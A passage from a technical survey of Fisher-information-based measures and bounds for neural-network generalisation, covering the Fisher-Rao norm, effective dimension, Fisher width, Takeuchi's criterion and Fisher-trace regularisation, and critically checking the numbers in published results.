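| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent on each. Ordinary Laplace did better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a much narrower prior there to get meaningful samples, and a narrower prior limits the noise in the null space. The accuracies support their explanation, but the negative log-likelihood of 0.001 they report for diffusion on Fashion-MNIST must be wrong, because misclassifying 9.4 per cent of the images requires at least 0.065.

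The null space is useful for judging uncertainty. If weights that give equal predictions on the training data disagree about a new input, the training data did not determine the prediction for that input. Pure symmetries such as rescaling never produce this disagreement, because they leave the prediction for every input unchanged. Miani and colleagues also used the surface of weights with equal training predictions in the two-stage noise for their PAC-Bayes bound.

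Separating the directions requires an accurate matrix, and Roy and colleagues warn that the diagonal and block-diagonal approximations common in large networks break the invariance that motivates the method. Their theory also assumes that the derivatives of the training outputs are linearly independent, which makes the set of equivalent weights a smooth surface. In the two-weight model with a true product of zero, this assumption fails at the origin, where all the derivatives are zero and the two lines of equivalent weights cross. The learning coefficient still has a definite value at the origin, but F is zero there and cannot be used to distinguish directions that change the outputs from those that do not.

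## Norms, dimensions and widths defined by the Fisher matrix

The PAC-Bayes and mutual-information bounds rely mostly on noise in the weights, but another kind of bound needs no noise. It limits the largest generalisation gap over a set of possible weights fixed before training, so it holds for whichever weights in the set training selects. The bound weakens as the set grows, and researchers have used the Fisher matrix to measure the set's size in at least three ways.

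### The Fisher-Rao norm

Changing the weights of the product model from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies the trace of F by about 50 but leaves w^T F w unchanged, because the change in the weights cancels the change in F. For this model, w^T F w = 4(w1 w2)², which is 4 for both pairs. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2019), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, named the square root of w^T F w the Fisher-Rao norm.

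The value of 4 follows from a general identity. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^D, where D is the number of weight layers. For any such function, the Jacobian times the weights equals D times the outputs, or Jw = Dz. The loss gradient multiplied by the weights is then D times z · ∂ℓ/∂z, and averaging the square gives

w^T F w = D² E[ (z · ∂ℓ/∂z)² ]

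One can therefore compute the norm from the outputs and the slopes of the loss, without the matrix.

For regression with noise of variance 1, the right-hand side is D² times the mean squared output. This solves the rescaling problem but discards nearly everything else about the weights. Two networks of the same depth that fit the same training targets perfectly have the same norm on the training inputs, no matter how differently they behave on new inputs. If every target is 1 or −1, their squared norm is D² whether the labels are real or random.

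Confident outputs also remain a problem. For a two-class classifier whose logits all have size a, the squared norm is D² a² p(1 − p). Raising a from 2 to 8, as in the previous section's example, lowers the squared norm from 0.42 D² to 0.02 D², while the gap in cross-entropy quadruples.

Liang and colleagues prove a generalisation result for deep linear networks. Such a network computes v · x for some vector v, however many layers it has, so limiting its Fisher-Rao norm limits the mean square of v · x. For the family of networks whose mean square is at most c², the Rademacher complexity (the ability to match random ±1 labels) is at most c√(p/N), where p is the number of inputs and N the number of examples. This bound does not depend on depth or width, and it equals 0.11 for 784 inputs, 60,000 examples and c = 1. It is in effect a result about linear regression, because these networks can represent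 only linear functions.

The same argument cannot work for ReLU networks of unlimited width. A wide enough ReLU network can output any pattern of 1s and −1s on the training images and nearly zero almost everywhere else. Its mean squared output on new data is then tiny, so even a small Fisher-Rao ball contains networks that have memorised arbitrary labels. A bound for ReLU networks would have to restrict something besides the Fisher-Rao norm.

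Early experiments supported the norm more strongly than the theory did. Liang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, varying the width and the share of random labels. The version of the norm computed with the training labels, which uses the empirical Fisher rather than F, fell along with the generalisation error as the networks got wider. It also tracked the generalisation gap when they randomised labels. Later comparisons across many more networks found that the norm predicts the gap poorly.

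### Counting distinguishable models

*A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) measures a whole model family instead of one weight vector. Its measure counts roughly how many models in the family can be distinguished using N examples. By the KL formula, a move dw with dw^T F dw = 1/N produces half a nat of evidence over N examples, which is too little to detect the move. The paper therefore divides weight space into boxes of about that size, with side √(2π/N) in Fisher distance. The 2π comes from Rissanen's formula for stochastic complexity, the paper's starting point.

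Suppose the weights fill a cube of side 1, F is the same everywhere, and its eigenvectors lie along the edges. Write ρ for N/(2π). Along the i-th edge the cube has Fisher length √f_i, so covering it takes √(ρ f_i) boxes, rounded up. Even a completely sloppy direction takes one box. Replacing the rounded number with √(1 + ρ f_i) and multiplying over all directions gives √det(I + ρF) boxes in total. An ordinary solid of dimension k needs about ρ^(k/2) such boxes, and solving for k gives the effective dimension:

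d_eff = 2 ln( average over w of √det(I + ρ F̂(w)) ) / ln ρ

F̂ is F multiplied by a constant that makes its average trace equal to d. The trace is averaged because F usually varies with the weights.

If F is constant, the numerator is twice the term (1/2) Σ ln(1 + a_i) in the Bayesian evidence, for a prior with variance d/(2π tr F). With N = 10,000 and the five eigenvalues used throughout (1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.000001 and 0), the effective dimension is 1.9. As N grows, it slowly approaches 4, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In simulations with small neural networks, Berezniuk and colleagues found that the effective dimension was considerably smaller than d even for large N, which they attribute to the wide spread of the eigenvalues.

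### What the normalisation discards

Multiplying F by a constant leaves F̂ and the effective dimension unchanged. This is helpful if the constant reflects only the choice of units, but the overall size of F can also matter for generalisation. Take the model y = bwx + noise, with w between −1 and 1, unit noise and E[x²] = 1. Its effective dimension is about 1 for every nonzero b, but how much the model can overfit depends on b. With 10,000 examples, w is determined to within about 0.01 if b = 1 but is left undetermined if b = 0.001. In the second case, every allowed value of w gives nearly the same predictions, so the model can hardly overfit.

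A bound has to bring the size back in some other way. Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2020), in *The power of quantum neural networks*, do it with a constant M, which limits how fast the loss can change as the weights move. They replace ρ with gN/(2π ln N), where g is a constant between 0 and 1 that one can choose. For a loss with range B that is Lipschitz in the model's predictions, they prove that

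P( largest gap ≥ ξ ) ≤ c ρ^(d_eff/2) exp( −Nξ²/(2B²) ), with ξ = 4M/√ρ

The proof covers the weight space with about ρ^(d_eff/2) boxes. Within one box the gap changes by at most ξ/2, so it is enough to control the gap at each centre, where it is the difference between an average of N independent terms and its mean. Adding the failure probabilities of all the boxes gives the result. Without the factor c, the right-hand side drops below 1 once ξ exceeds B√(d_eff ln ρ / N). The effective dimension therefore replaces the number of weights used in older bounds, and it must be far below N for the bound to be useful.

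The theorem does not specify how the factor c depends on d. It also assumes that F̂ has full rank at every setting of the weights and that its logarithm changes at a limited rate. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this, and extend the proof by replacing the model with a discretised version.

Abbas and colleagues compared models with up to 100 parameters. With 40 parameters, most Fisher eigenvalues of the classical networks were around 10^−14 and a few were very large. The eigenvalues of one type of quantum neural network were spread much more evenly, so it had a higher effective dimension. Abbas and colleagues count this as an advantage because a model with more capacity can express more functions. In a test with eight parameters, the quantum network also reached a lower training loss. Capacity of this kind helps a model fit its training data, but the fit may not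 carry over to new data.

### The local effective dimension

The global measure averages over all possible weights, most of which training never visits. In *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) average only over a ball of radius ε around the trained weights, and normalise F within that ball. They computed this local measure for fully connected networks with two hidden layers, using K-FAC to approximate F.

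In one experiment, networks were trained with 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training labels replaced by random ones, until the loss reached zero or 600 epochs had passed. The networks had about 100,000 weights for MNIST and 10 million for CIFAR-10. On both data sets, the local effective dimension and the generalisation error rose with the share of random labels. Fitting noise seems to require more active directions, which agrees with the earlier finding that random labels take more information to store.

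A second experiment varied the size of the network. Larger networks had a lower generalisation error, and their effective dimension was also lower, but only after it was divided by d. This division could produce the trend by itself, whereas it makes no difference in the random-label experiment, where the size is fixed. For example, if d_eff grew from 20,000 to 30,000 while d grew from 100,000 to a million, the ratio would fall from 0.2 to 0.03, but the bound would get worse because it depends on d_eff.

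The local bound has the same form as the global one, with ξ = 4Mε/√ρ and an extra factor that can grow exponentially with d. Abbas and colleagues present it as nonvacuous for an MNIST network with about 100,000 weights. For a hypothetical sample size of N = 500,000 (MNIST has only 60,000 training images), they report an effective dimension of 23,474, a gap of at most 0.0013, and a failure probability whose logarithm is −98,507. Substituting their stated settings into the theorem gives a logarithm of about +34,000, so the bound is vacuous.

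A more basic problem is that the theorem requires a ball whose centre does not depend on the training sample, but the trained weights do depend on it. Jia and Su's determinant bound violated the same condition. One could repair the proof by covering the weight space with balls in advance and applying the theorem to all of them, but the bound would then depend on the number of weights again. For 100,000 weights between −1 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, the cover needs at least 10^100,000 balls, which adds at least 230,000 to the logarithm of the failure probability.

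Abbas and colleagues also prove that small errors in F cause only small errors in the effective dimension, which matters because K-FAC only approximates F. However, their bound on the error contains one over the average of √det F̂, which is infinite if F has a zero eigenvalue everywhere.

### Two scales

Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, remove the full-rank assumption. Limiting how fast log F can change forces every eigenvalue to stay above some positive number, so they limit the change in F itself. They first cut the weight space into cubes of side ε^ζ, small enough for F to be nearly constant in each, and then cover every cube with Fisher balls of radius ε. The exponent ζ lies between 0 and 1. Counting the balls leads to

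d_ζ = ζd + ln( average over w of det(I + ε^(ζ−1) F̂(w)^(1/2)) ) / |ln ε|

At ζ = 0 this is essentially the earlier effective dimension. For larger ζ, it also includes part of the plain parameter count, because the division of the space into cubes does not depend on F.

The generalisation bound limits the gap to a constant times (ln N/(gN))^(3/8), with a failure probability that depends on d_ζ. Besides the condition on F, it requires a smooth model, a bounded Lipschitz loss, probability densities that stay between two positive constants, and ζ of at least 2/3. Because of this last requirement, d_ζ is never below 2d/3, or 6.7 million for a network with 10 million weights, even if F is zero in almost every direction. Datres and colleagues say they can guarantee a nonvacuous result only when the number of examples is large compared with the number of weights.

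The experiments use ζ = 0, so they do not test the quantity in the theorem. They also compare the measure with training loss, not with the generalisation gap. Three small networks for the Covertype data set, which classifies forest cover, had 976, 1,005 and 1,007 weights. The network with 1,005 weights has a bottleneck layer of two units and had the lowest effective dimension, so the measure depends on more than the parameter count. Which of the other two had the higher dimension depended on ε. The network with 976 weights had the higher dimension at coarse resolution and reached the lower training loss with 10,000 examples. The network with 1,007 weights had the higher dimension at fine resolution and reached the lower training loss with 100,000 examples.

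To compute the measure one layer at a time, Datres and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each layer's output and treat the hidden activations as part of what the model predicts. The resulting F is block-diagonal, but it is no longer the Fisher matrix of the final predictions. The product model, for example, no longer has a zero eigenvalue, because changing the weights in a way that leaves the output the same still changes the distribution of the noisy hidden activation.

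### Fisher width

Vu (2026), in *Fisher Width*, adapts a standard measure of the size of a set. The Gaussian width of a set T is the average, over random Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value that g · v takes for any v in T. A long thin set has a small width because most random vectors are nearly perpendicular to it. Fisher width first stretches T according to the Fisher matrix at a chosen base point:

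w_F(T) = E_g [ max over v in T of g · F^(1/2) v ]

Stiff directions count for more and sloppy ones for less.

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B. Suppose also that for any two weight vectors in T, the losses on every example differ by at most L times the Fisher distance √((w − w′)^T F (w − w′)). Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap in T is at most

C L w_F(T − T)/√N + B √( ln(1/δ)/(2N) )

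where T − T contains all differences between two members of T, and C is an unspecified universal constant. (The loss has to be zero at one reference point in T, or else the bound covers the loss relative to that point.) The proof uses chaining, which approximates each member of T by a sequence of ever finer grids, so it avoids the crude sum over boxes behind the effective dimension.

The dependence on width is correct in at least one case. Vu proves that, for an exponential family with log loss and data drawn from the model at the base point, √N times the expected largest gap over a small ball approaches the ball's Fisher width.

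For a ball of radius r, the width lies between 0.80 r√(tr F) and r√(tr F). Vu writes the trace as the largest eigenvalue times an effective Fisher dimension, tr F/f_max. This number equals d if all eigenvalues are equal, and it never exceeds the rank. For the five eigenvalues it gives the lowest of the counts introduced so far:

| Count, for N = 10,000 and s0 = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 4 |
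| Eigenvalues above the Hessian threshold of Yang and colleagues | 3 |
| MacKay's effective number of parameters | 2.5 |
| Effective dimension (ρ = N/(2π)) | 1.9 |
| Effective Fisher dimension | 1.01 |

The effective Fisher dimension does not depend on N, so it cannot be used to tell which directions the data determine. It can also be low for an untrained network. In the random wide networks that Karakida and colleagues analysed, the largest eigenvalue makes up a fixed share of the trace, so this dimension stays bounded however wide the network is.

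The bound also depends on the number of weights, d, through L. For log loss the gradient is minus the score s, and the average of s^T F^-1 s over labels drawn from the model is d. At least one example must have a value of d or more, so L is at least √d if the base point lies inside T and the condition covers every possible label. For a logistic regression with 784 weights, a width of 1.46 for the unit ball and 10,000 examples, as in one of Vu's experiments, the first term of the bound is then at least 0.82 C.

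Vu assumes throughout that F is positive definite. If F had a zero eigenvalue, two different weight vectors could be at zero Fisher distance, and the condition on L would require their losses to be identical. In the product model at (1, 1), a step along the null direction changes the output, so no finite L satisfies the condition. Vu verifies the condition for logistic and softmax regression and leaves open whether it holds for neural networks.

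The tests, all on MNIST, cover logistic regression on the digits 0 and 1, ten-class softmax regression, and ridge regression, so they likewise involve no neural networks with hidden layers. F seems to be singular even in these models. With standardised pixels and unit noise, the trace for ridge regression equals the number of pixels that vary across images, and the published figures imply that about 598 of the 784 do.

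Strengthening the penalty on large weights raised the Fisher width of the unit ball in both classifiers. For logistic regression, the width rose from 0.028 with no penalty to 8.25 with the strongest one, probably because the penalty keeps the predictions less confident, which makes p(1 − p) larger. A penalty normally reduces overfitting, whereas the larger width alone would suggest more of it. The comparison also keeps the radius of the ball at 1 for every penalty. A stronger penalty confines the weights to a smaller region, so a fair measure of the model family would use a smaller ball.

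Vu then trained the softmax model on 200 to 20,000 examples with four penalty strengths. For each penalty, the gap was close to linear in 1/√N, with an R² of at least 0.935. All 28 averaged gaps lay below 2.67 times w_F/√N, but Vu chose the constant after seeing them, and a large enough constant would always put them below the bound. The scaling with 1/√N supports the general form of the bound, but many other bounds share that form, and the scaling does not show that the width predicts which model has the smaller gap.

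### Which changes of parameters matter

The two-weight regression from the first section has a Fisher matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0.0001. If we measure the second weight in units 100 times larger, the matrix becomes the identity, but the model can still represent the same functions. With N = 10,000 and ρ = N/(2π), the effective dimension rises from 1.13 to 2.00, and the effective Fisher dimension rises from 1.0001 to 2. The Fisher-Rao norm stays the same, because the second weight's value shrinks by a factor of 100, which cancels the 10,000-fold increase in its diagonal entry.

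The local effective dimension, which Abbas and colleagues describe as scale invariant, is invariant only when all of F changes by the same factor. For example, take the sum of two product models, w1 w2 x1 + w3 w4 x2, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and all four weights equal to 1. Changing w1 to 10 and w2 to 0.1 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the effective dimension in a very small ball from 2.19 to 1.84.

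The Fisher-Rao norm can change under a nonlinear reparameterisation. Writing a weight as w = v³ multiplies its squared norm by 9. Replacing the two weights of the product model with the single weight u = w1 w2 lowers the squared norm from 4 to 1, because the model then has one layer instead of two.

| Change that leaves the functions the same | Fisher-Rao norm | Effective dimension | Fisher width, with T converted too |
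|---|---|---|---|
| Same new unit for every weight | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Different units for different weights | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
| Rescaling between ReLU layers | Unchanged | Can change | Unchanged |
| Smooth nonlinear change of coordinates | Can change | Can change | Unchanged |

Fisher width has the broadest invariance, but only because the set T changes along with the coordinates. Vu's experiments use a unit ball in the original coordinates, and Fisher width is not invariant for such a ball. In the product model, the unit ball has a Fisher width of 1.13 at (1, 1) and 7.98 at (10, 0.1).

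## How well Fisher-based quantities predict the generalisation gap

A bound has to hold for every network it covers, while a predictor only has to rise and fall with the gap. A number that always equals a thousandth of the gap would therefore rank networks perfectly, even though it is too small to be an upper bound. A vacuous bound always holds but predicts nothing, and a proven bound can even rise as the error falls. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) cites bounds based on spectral norms that do this as the training set grows.

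Several Fisher-based quantities that fail as bounds could still be good predictors of the generalisation gap. Takeuchi's information criterion, published in 1976, has the best theoretical support among them. It combines curvature with gradient noise.

### Takeuchi's information criterion

The criterion estimates the generalisation gap for a model whose assumptions may be wrong. Let w0 be the weights with the lowest expected loss on new data, and ŵ the weights with the lowest training loss. Averaged over training sets, the training loss at w0 equals the expected loss, so the average gap comes from using ŵ instead of w0.

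The training gradient at w0, written g, is the average of N independent per-example gradients. The expected loss has its minimum at w0, so g has mean zero and covariance C/N. If the loss is roughly quadratic with curvature H, the training loss is lowest at

ŵ ≈ w0 − H^-1 g

Moving there lowers the training loss by (1/2) g^T H^-1 g and raises the expected loss by the same amount. The gap is the sum of the two, and its average over training sets is

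expected gap ≈ tr(H^-1 C)/N

Both matrices here are averages over the true data distribution. If the model is correct, H equals C, the trace is d, and the gap is d/N, as in the Akaike criterion.

Some papers omit the factor of 1/N. Naganuma and colleagues omit it in their main formulas, although their appendix correctly derives the trace as N times the gap. The omission makes the estimated gap N times too large, but it does not change the ranking of networks trained on the same number of examples.

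In the earlier example, where the model assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, H and F are 1 and C is 4. With 100 numbers, the criterion gives the exact gap, 0.04 nats, while the d/N formula gives 0.01.

We could not have got this answer from curvature alone, because H and F are 1 whatever the true variance is. In the two-weight regression, the stiff and sloppy weights added equally to the gap, and in a misspecified model a flat direction can add more than a stiff one. If the gradient variance along a direction is 1, the direction adds 1/N to the gap when its curvature is 1 but 100/N when its curvature is 0.01, because the same noise moves the weights much further. Thomas and colleagues point out more generally that the gap arises from the difference between the sample and the true distribution, which curvature does not measure.

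The exact criterion is also unaffected by rescaling, because changing the units of a weight multiplies the matching entries of H and C by the same factors, which cancel in H^-1 C. But the derivation assumes a single well-defined minimum, an invertible H and far more examples than weights, and all three assumptions fail for large neural networks.

### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues tested the criterion on networks small enough to compute the matrices exactly, using greyscale images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One series varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units, and another randomised between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels. The criterion followed the generalisation gap more closely than either d/N or the sensitivity of the loss to the input.

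A broader test covered logistic regression, fully connected networks and small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with training sets of 5,000 to 50,000 images. The scatter plots show a close match between the criterion and the gap, and a much weaker relation between the gap and the trace of H.

Most eigenvalues of H were close to zero, so those below a thousandth of the largest were discarded before H was inverted. Lower cutoffs sometimes made the estimate of the generalisation gap very noisy, and higher ones made it far too low. The estimate therefore depends on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff.

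Replacing H with F in the criterion lost almost no accuracy. The approximation tr(C)/tr(F) takes less compute because it needs no inverse, but it overestimated small gaps. It works at all because C was nearly a multiple of F in the trained networks. If C = αF and F has k nonzero eigenvalues, the criterion's trace is kα and the ratio of traces is α. (The paper mistakenly gives the ratio as dα.) The ratio therefore does not depend on how many directions the data constrain. For a correct model, it equals 1 whatever the number of parameters d, although the gap grows with d.

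A bigger limitation is that Thomas and colleagues computed H and C from test images. Anyone with labelled test images can measure the gap directly, and C computed from them partly contains the answer, because misclassified images have large gradients. The earlier classifier with confident outputs, which mislabels no training images and 5 per cent of new ones, illustrates the problem. For its last layer, the ratio works out as follows:

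| Size of the logits | Gap in cross-entropy (nats) | tr(C)/tr(F), new images | tr(C)/tr(F), training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 149 | 0.0003 |

The ratio ranks the three cases correctly with new images but in reverse order with training images. Some of the criterion's success in experiments may therefore come from the held-out labels rather than the geometry of the minimum.

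### More than 5,000 networks

Naganuma and colleagues extended the test to more than 5,000 trained models, covering 12 architectures and four data sets. The largest architecture was VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights. They expected the criterion to work for networks that stay close to their linear approximation during training, and used a large d/N as a rough sign of this. They left out batch normalisation and data augmentation, which can move training away from this approximation. They estimated the criterion from validation data.

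The exact matrices were too large for all but the smallest networks, so they used several shortcuts. They replaced H with F and estimated F with one sampled label per input. They then ignored correlations between layers, ignored correlations between all weights, or used only the ratio of traces. The correlations below are for the ratio:

| Network and data | d/N | Rank correlation with the gap | Linear correlation with the gap |
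|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.02 | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| 2 layers, shrunken MNIST | 0.09 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| 6 layers, MNIST | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Simple convolutional network, MNIST | 269 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-10 | 123 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-8, CIFAR-100 | 123 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The correlation is strong in the large networks but has the wrong sign in the two smallest. Part of that failure comes from the approximation. Using full matrices changed the rank correlation from −0.46 to 0.53 for the two-layer network, but the correlation for the three-layer network was still negative, at −0.62.

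The ratio d/N does not fully explain the differences in rank correlation, since a three-layer network with skip connections and no activation functions reached 0.93 at a d/N of only 0.02. Two experiments that raised d/N while keeping the type of network the same give more convincing evidence that the ratio matters. Cutting the shrunken MNIST to 5 per cent of its images raised the rank correlation for a three-layer linear network from 0.28 to 0.81. Widening a nonlinear network with skip connections raised it from −0.19 to 0.83.

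Both changes also make overfitting easier. The correlation may appear because the gaps become large enough to measure and the validation gradients reflect the errors, rather than because the network behaves like its linearisation. Naganuma and colleagues did not measure how far the networks departed from their linearisations, and they acknowledge that d/N alone is not enough.

The theory does not cover the best results either. The derivation assumes that the number of examples N grows while the number of weights d stays fixed, but VGG-16 had over 3,000 weights per example. The argument that the Fisher matrix F is positive definite in the linear regime also fails, because F shares only its nonzero eigenvalues with the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the output gradients of different examples. The high correlations were found experimentally and still need an explanation.

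On MNIST and the CIFAR data sets, none of the traces of H, F and C correlated with the generalisation gap on its own. This is direct evidence against using the size of F alone to predict the gap, at least for these networks.

The ratio is quick to compute, taking about 11 seconds for VGG-16 on one graphics processor. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021), a tool for monitoring training, includes a similar estimate computed from small batches. Naganuma and colleagues also used Takeuchi's criterion to speed up a search for good training settings. They used successive halving, which trains many candidates briefly, drops the worst and continues with the rest. For ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, the search found the best setting when candidates were judged by Takeuchi's criterion and the third-best when they were judged by validation loss. This was a single search on one problem, so the difference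 could easily be luck.

### Large comparisons of measures

A measure can seem to predict generalisation well because its inventors tested it on only a few favourable networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied width, depth and common training settings, and looked for measures that might be causally related to generalisation. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the study did not systematically vary the difficulty of the data or the size of the training set.

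In Naganuma and colleagues' review of this work, measures of sharpness correlate strongly with the generalisation gap, while products of the layers' spectral norms correlate only weakly. The variance of the gradients is promising for some architectures but not others, and the Fisher-Rao norm does not capture generalisation well. The comparison left out Takeuchi's criterion because it required too much computation. The result for sharpness is only indirect evidence that Fisher-based quantities predict the gap, because many sharpness measures gauge how much noise the weights can tolerate, without computing any eigenvalues.

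Jiang and colleagues scored each measure mainly by its average performance, which can hide serious failures. Suppose one measure correctly predicts the direction of the gap's movement in 95 per cent of comparisons for nine kinds of change, such as a new learning rate or width, but is always wrong when the training set grows. Its average is 85.5 per cent. A measure that is right 80 per cent of the time for all ten kinds has a lower average but would be safer to use when deciding whether to collect more data.

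*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the earlier comparison, using 1.6 million ranking evaluations on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Each evaluation checked whether a measure and the generalisation error moved in the same direction when the experimental conditions changed. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of conditions, but only on SVHN.

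This test is demanding because a measure fails if it does badly under even one set of conditions. It suits a theory meant to explain generalisation, which should not consistently predict the wrong direction of change under any conditions. Valle-Pérez and Louis argue that, for practical use, the right test depends on the application. Someone choosing between architectures can use a measure that predicts the effect of training-set size badly.

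Later work has been no more encouraging. In two 2023 studies summarised by Naganuma and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues found the link between sharpness and generalisation less robust than earlier experiments suggested, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that higher learning rates and sharpness-aware minimisation lower the largest Hessian eigenvalue, but that the benefit for generalisation vanishes at large batch sizes. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton also found that batch normalisation improved generalisation without consistently lowering that eigenvalue. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, and its tests on modern image classifiers include PAC-Bayes flatness measures.

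The most recent comparison that Naganuma and colleagues describe, by Nakai and colleagues (2026), covers more than 40 measures and 10,000 training configurations. No measure was predictive in every setting, and the ranking of whole families of measures could reverse with the architecture or the type of new data. Information criteria often predicted almost nothing when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, but could become highly predictive when the distribution changed. Naganuma also co-authored this comparison. Its results are hard to square with the correlations above 0.9 in the table, perhaps partly because the 5,000 networks were trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation.

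In 2024 Gastpar and colleagues proved that, for models with more weights than training examples, no bound computed only from the training data can be tight for every learning algorithm and data distribution. A measure may still work for the algorithms and data people use in practice, but that does not guarantee it will work for others.

### Penalising the trace of F

If a large Fisher matrix causes poor generalisation, keeping it small during training should help. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They first measured the trace of F within the first two to seven epochs, around the time it peaks. On ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small learning rates led to a higher early trace and lower final test accuracy. Each comparison used only three learning rates, and the learning rate could affect accuracy other than through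 the trace.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then penalised the trace of the Fisher matrix, tr(F), directly. For each image in a batch of size B, they drew a label from the model's predictions and computed the loss gradient. They averaged these gradients over the batch and added a multiple of the average's squared length to the training loss. Each image's gradient has zero mean over labels drawn from the model, so the cross terms between images cancel on average and the expected penalty is proportional to tr(F)/B. They nevertheless present the averaging as an approximation that works well in practice.

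With a learning rate 10 to 30 times too small, the penalty raised test accuracy from 52.6 to 56.7 per cent for a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet and from 71.3 to 79.7 per cent for a small network on CIFAR-10. Both results beat training with the best learning rate and no penalty. The penalty also helped in four of five settings that already used the best learning rate and data augmentation:

| Network and data | Best learning rate | With the Fisher penalty |
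|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.8% | 65.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 74.2% |

The penalty worked best when it started early, though a short delay sometimes helped. It also reduced memorisation of wrong labels. With a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels randomised, it raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7 to 60.2 per cent. Jastrzębski and colleagues explain that images with random labels tend to have larger gradients, so a penalty on gradient size slows learning on those images most.

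These gains are substantial, but they do not isolate F as the cause. One control experiment drew labels uniformly at random instead of from the model's predictions, so the penalty no longer measured the Fisher trace. This penalty did about as well, reaching 79.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 with the small learning rate, against 79.7 for the Fisher penalty. Jastrzębski and colleagues point out that the two penalties nearly coincide early in training, when the predictions are close to uniform, and take the result as evidence that the early phase matters. The result is equally compatible with a general benefit from keeping gradients small.

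The peak values of the trace raise further doubts. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation, they compare with test accuracy as follows:

| Training method | Peak trace of F | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate, no penalty | 148 | 36.9% |
| Small rate, penalty on the gradient with respect to the input | 103 | 45.3% |
| Small rate, Fisher penalty | 65 | 49.9% |
| Small rate, gradient penalty with uniform random labels | 63 | 48.3% |
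| Small rate, gradient penalty with training labels | 59 | 47.4% |
| Best learning rate, no penalty | 51 | 45.9% |

Accuracy improved greatly as the Fisher trace fell from 148 to 65, but declined as the trace fell further. An extremely high trace may well be a warning sign, but the trace did not rank the better networks correctly.

The penalty also changes how well the network fits its training data. On TinyImageNet with the small learning rate, it cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 47 to 24 percentage points. About 19 of those 23 points came from lower training accuracy and only 4 from higher test accuracy.

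### The determinant and its substitute

Jia and Su's determinant bound fails because its prior depends on the training sample, but they also tested the determinant as a predictor of the generalisation gap. They computed the loss gradients for random subsets of the training images, formed the matrix of inner products between the gradients, and averaged its log-determinant over many subsets. The gradients used the training labels, so this quantity is closer to the empirical Fisher than to F.

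Three experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 varied, in turn, the number of extra images with random labels, the amount of data augmentation and the batch size. The log-determinant of the Fisher information matrix followed the test error in all three. Two measures of the Hessian, its Frobenius norm and its largest eigenvalue, did not follow it when the augmentation changed. These results favour the log-determinant, but they cover only one architecture and one data set.

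The log-determinant is also very sensitive to how closely the network fits its labels. If every gradient shrinks by 10 per cent, the log-determinant for 100 images falls by 21. Jia and Su checked that training losses were similar within each experiment, and in a later comparison they rescaled the outputs to make the fit equal.

The determinant proved impractical as a regulariser because differentiating it takes a lot of computation and minimising it would push the smallest eigenvalues to zero. Jia and Su instead penalised the trace, which gives an upper bound on the determinant because the average of the eigenvalues is never smaller than their geometric mean. This bound can be very loose. Jia and Su approximated the trace by splitting each batch into eight parts and averaging the squared lengths of the parts' gradients, again with the training labels, so the regulariser is a gradient penalty.

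| Network and data | Test error without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 8.52% | 7.55% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8.50% | 7.89% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.61% | 4.37% |
| Plain convolutional network, CIFAR-100 | 31.12% | 29.27% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 22.54% | 22.23% |
| Wide ResNet, reduced-size ImageNet | 35.52% | 34.99% |

The improvements are consistent but mostly small, and the one for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 is about the size of the variation between runs. The penalty also lowered the log-determinant in the three networks where Jia and Su checked it. That fits their theory, but any method that makes the gradients smaller or more alike would tend to lower it too.

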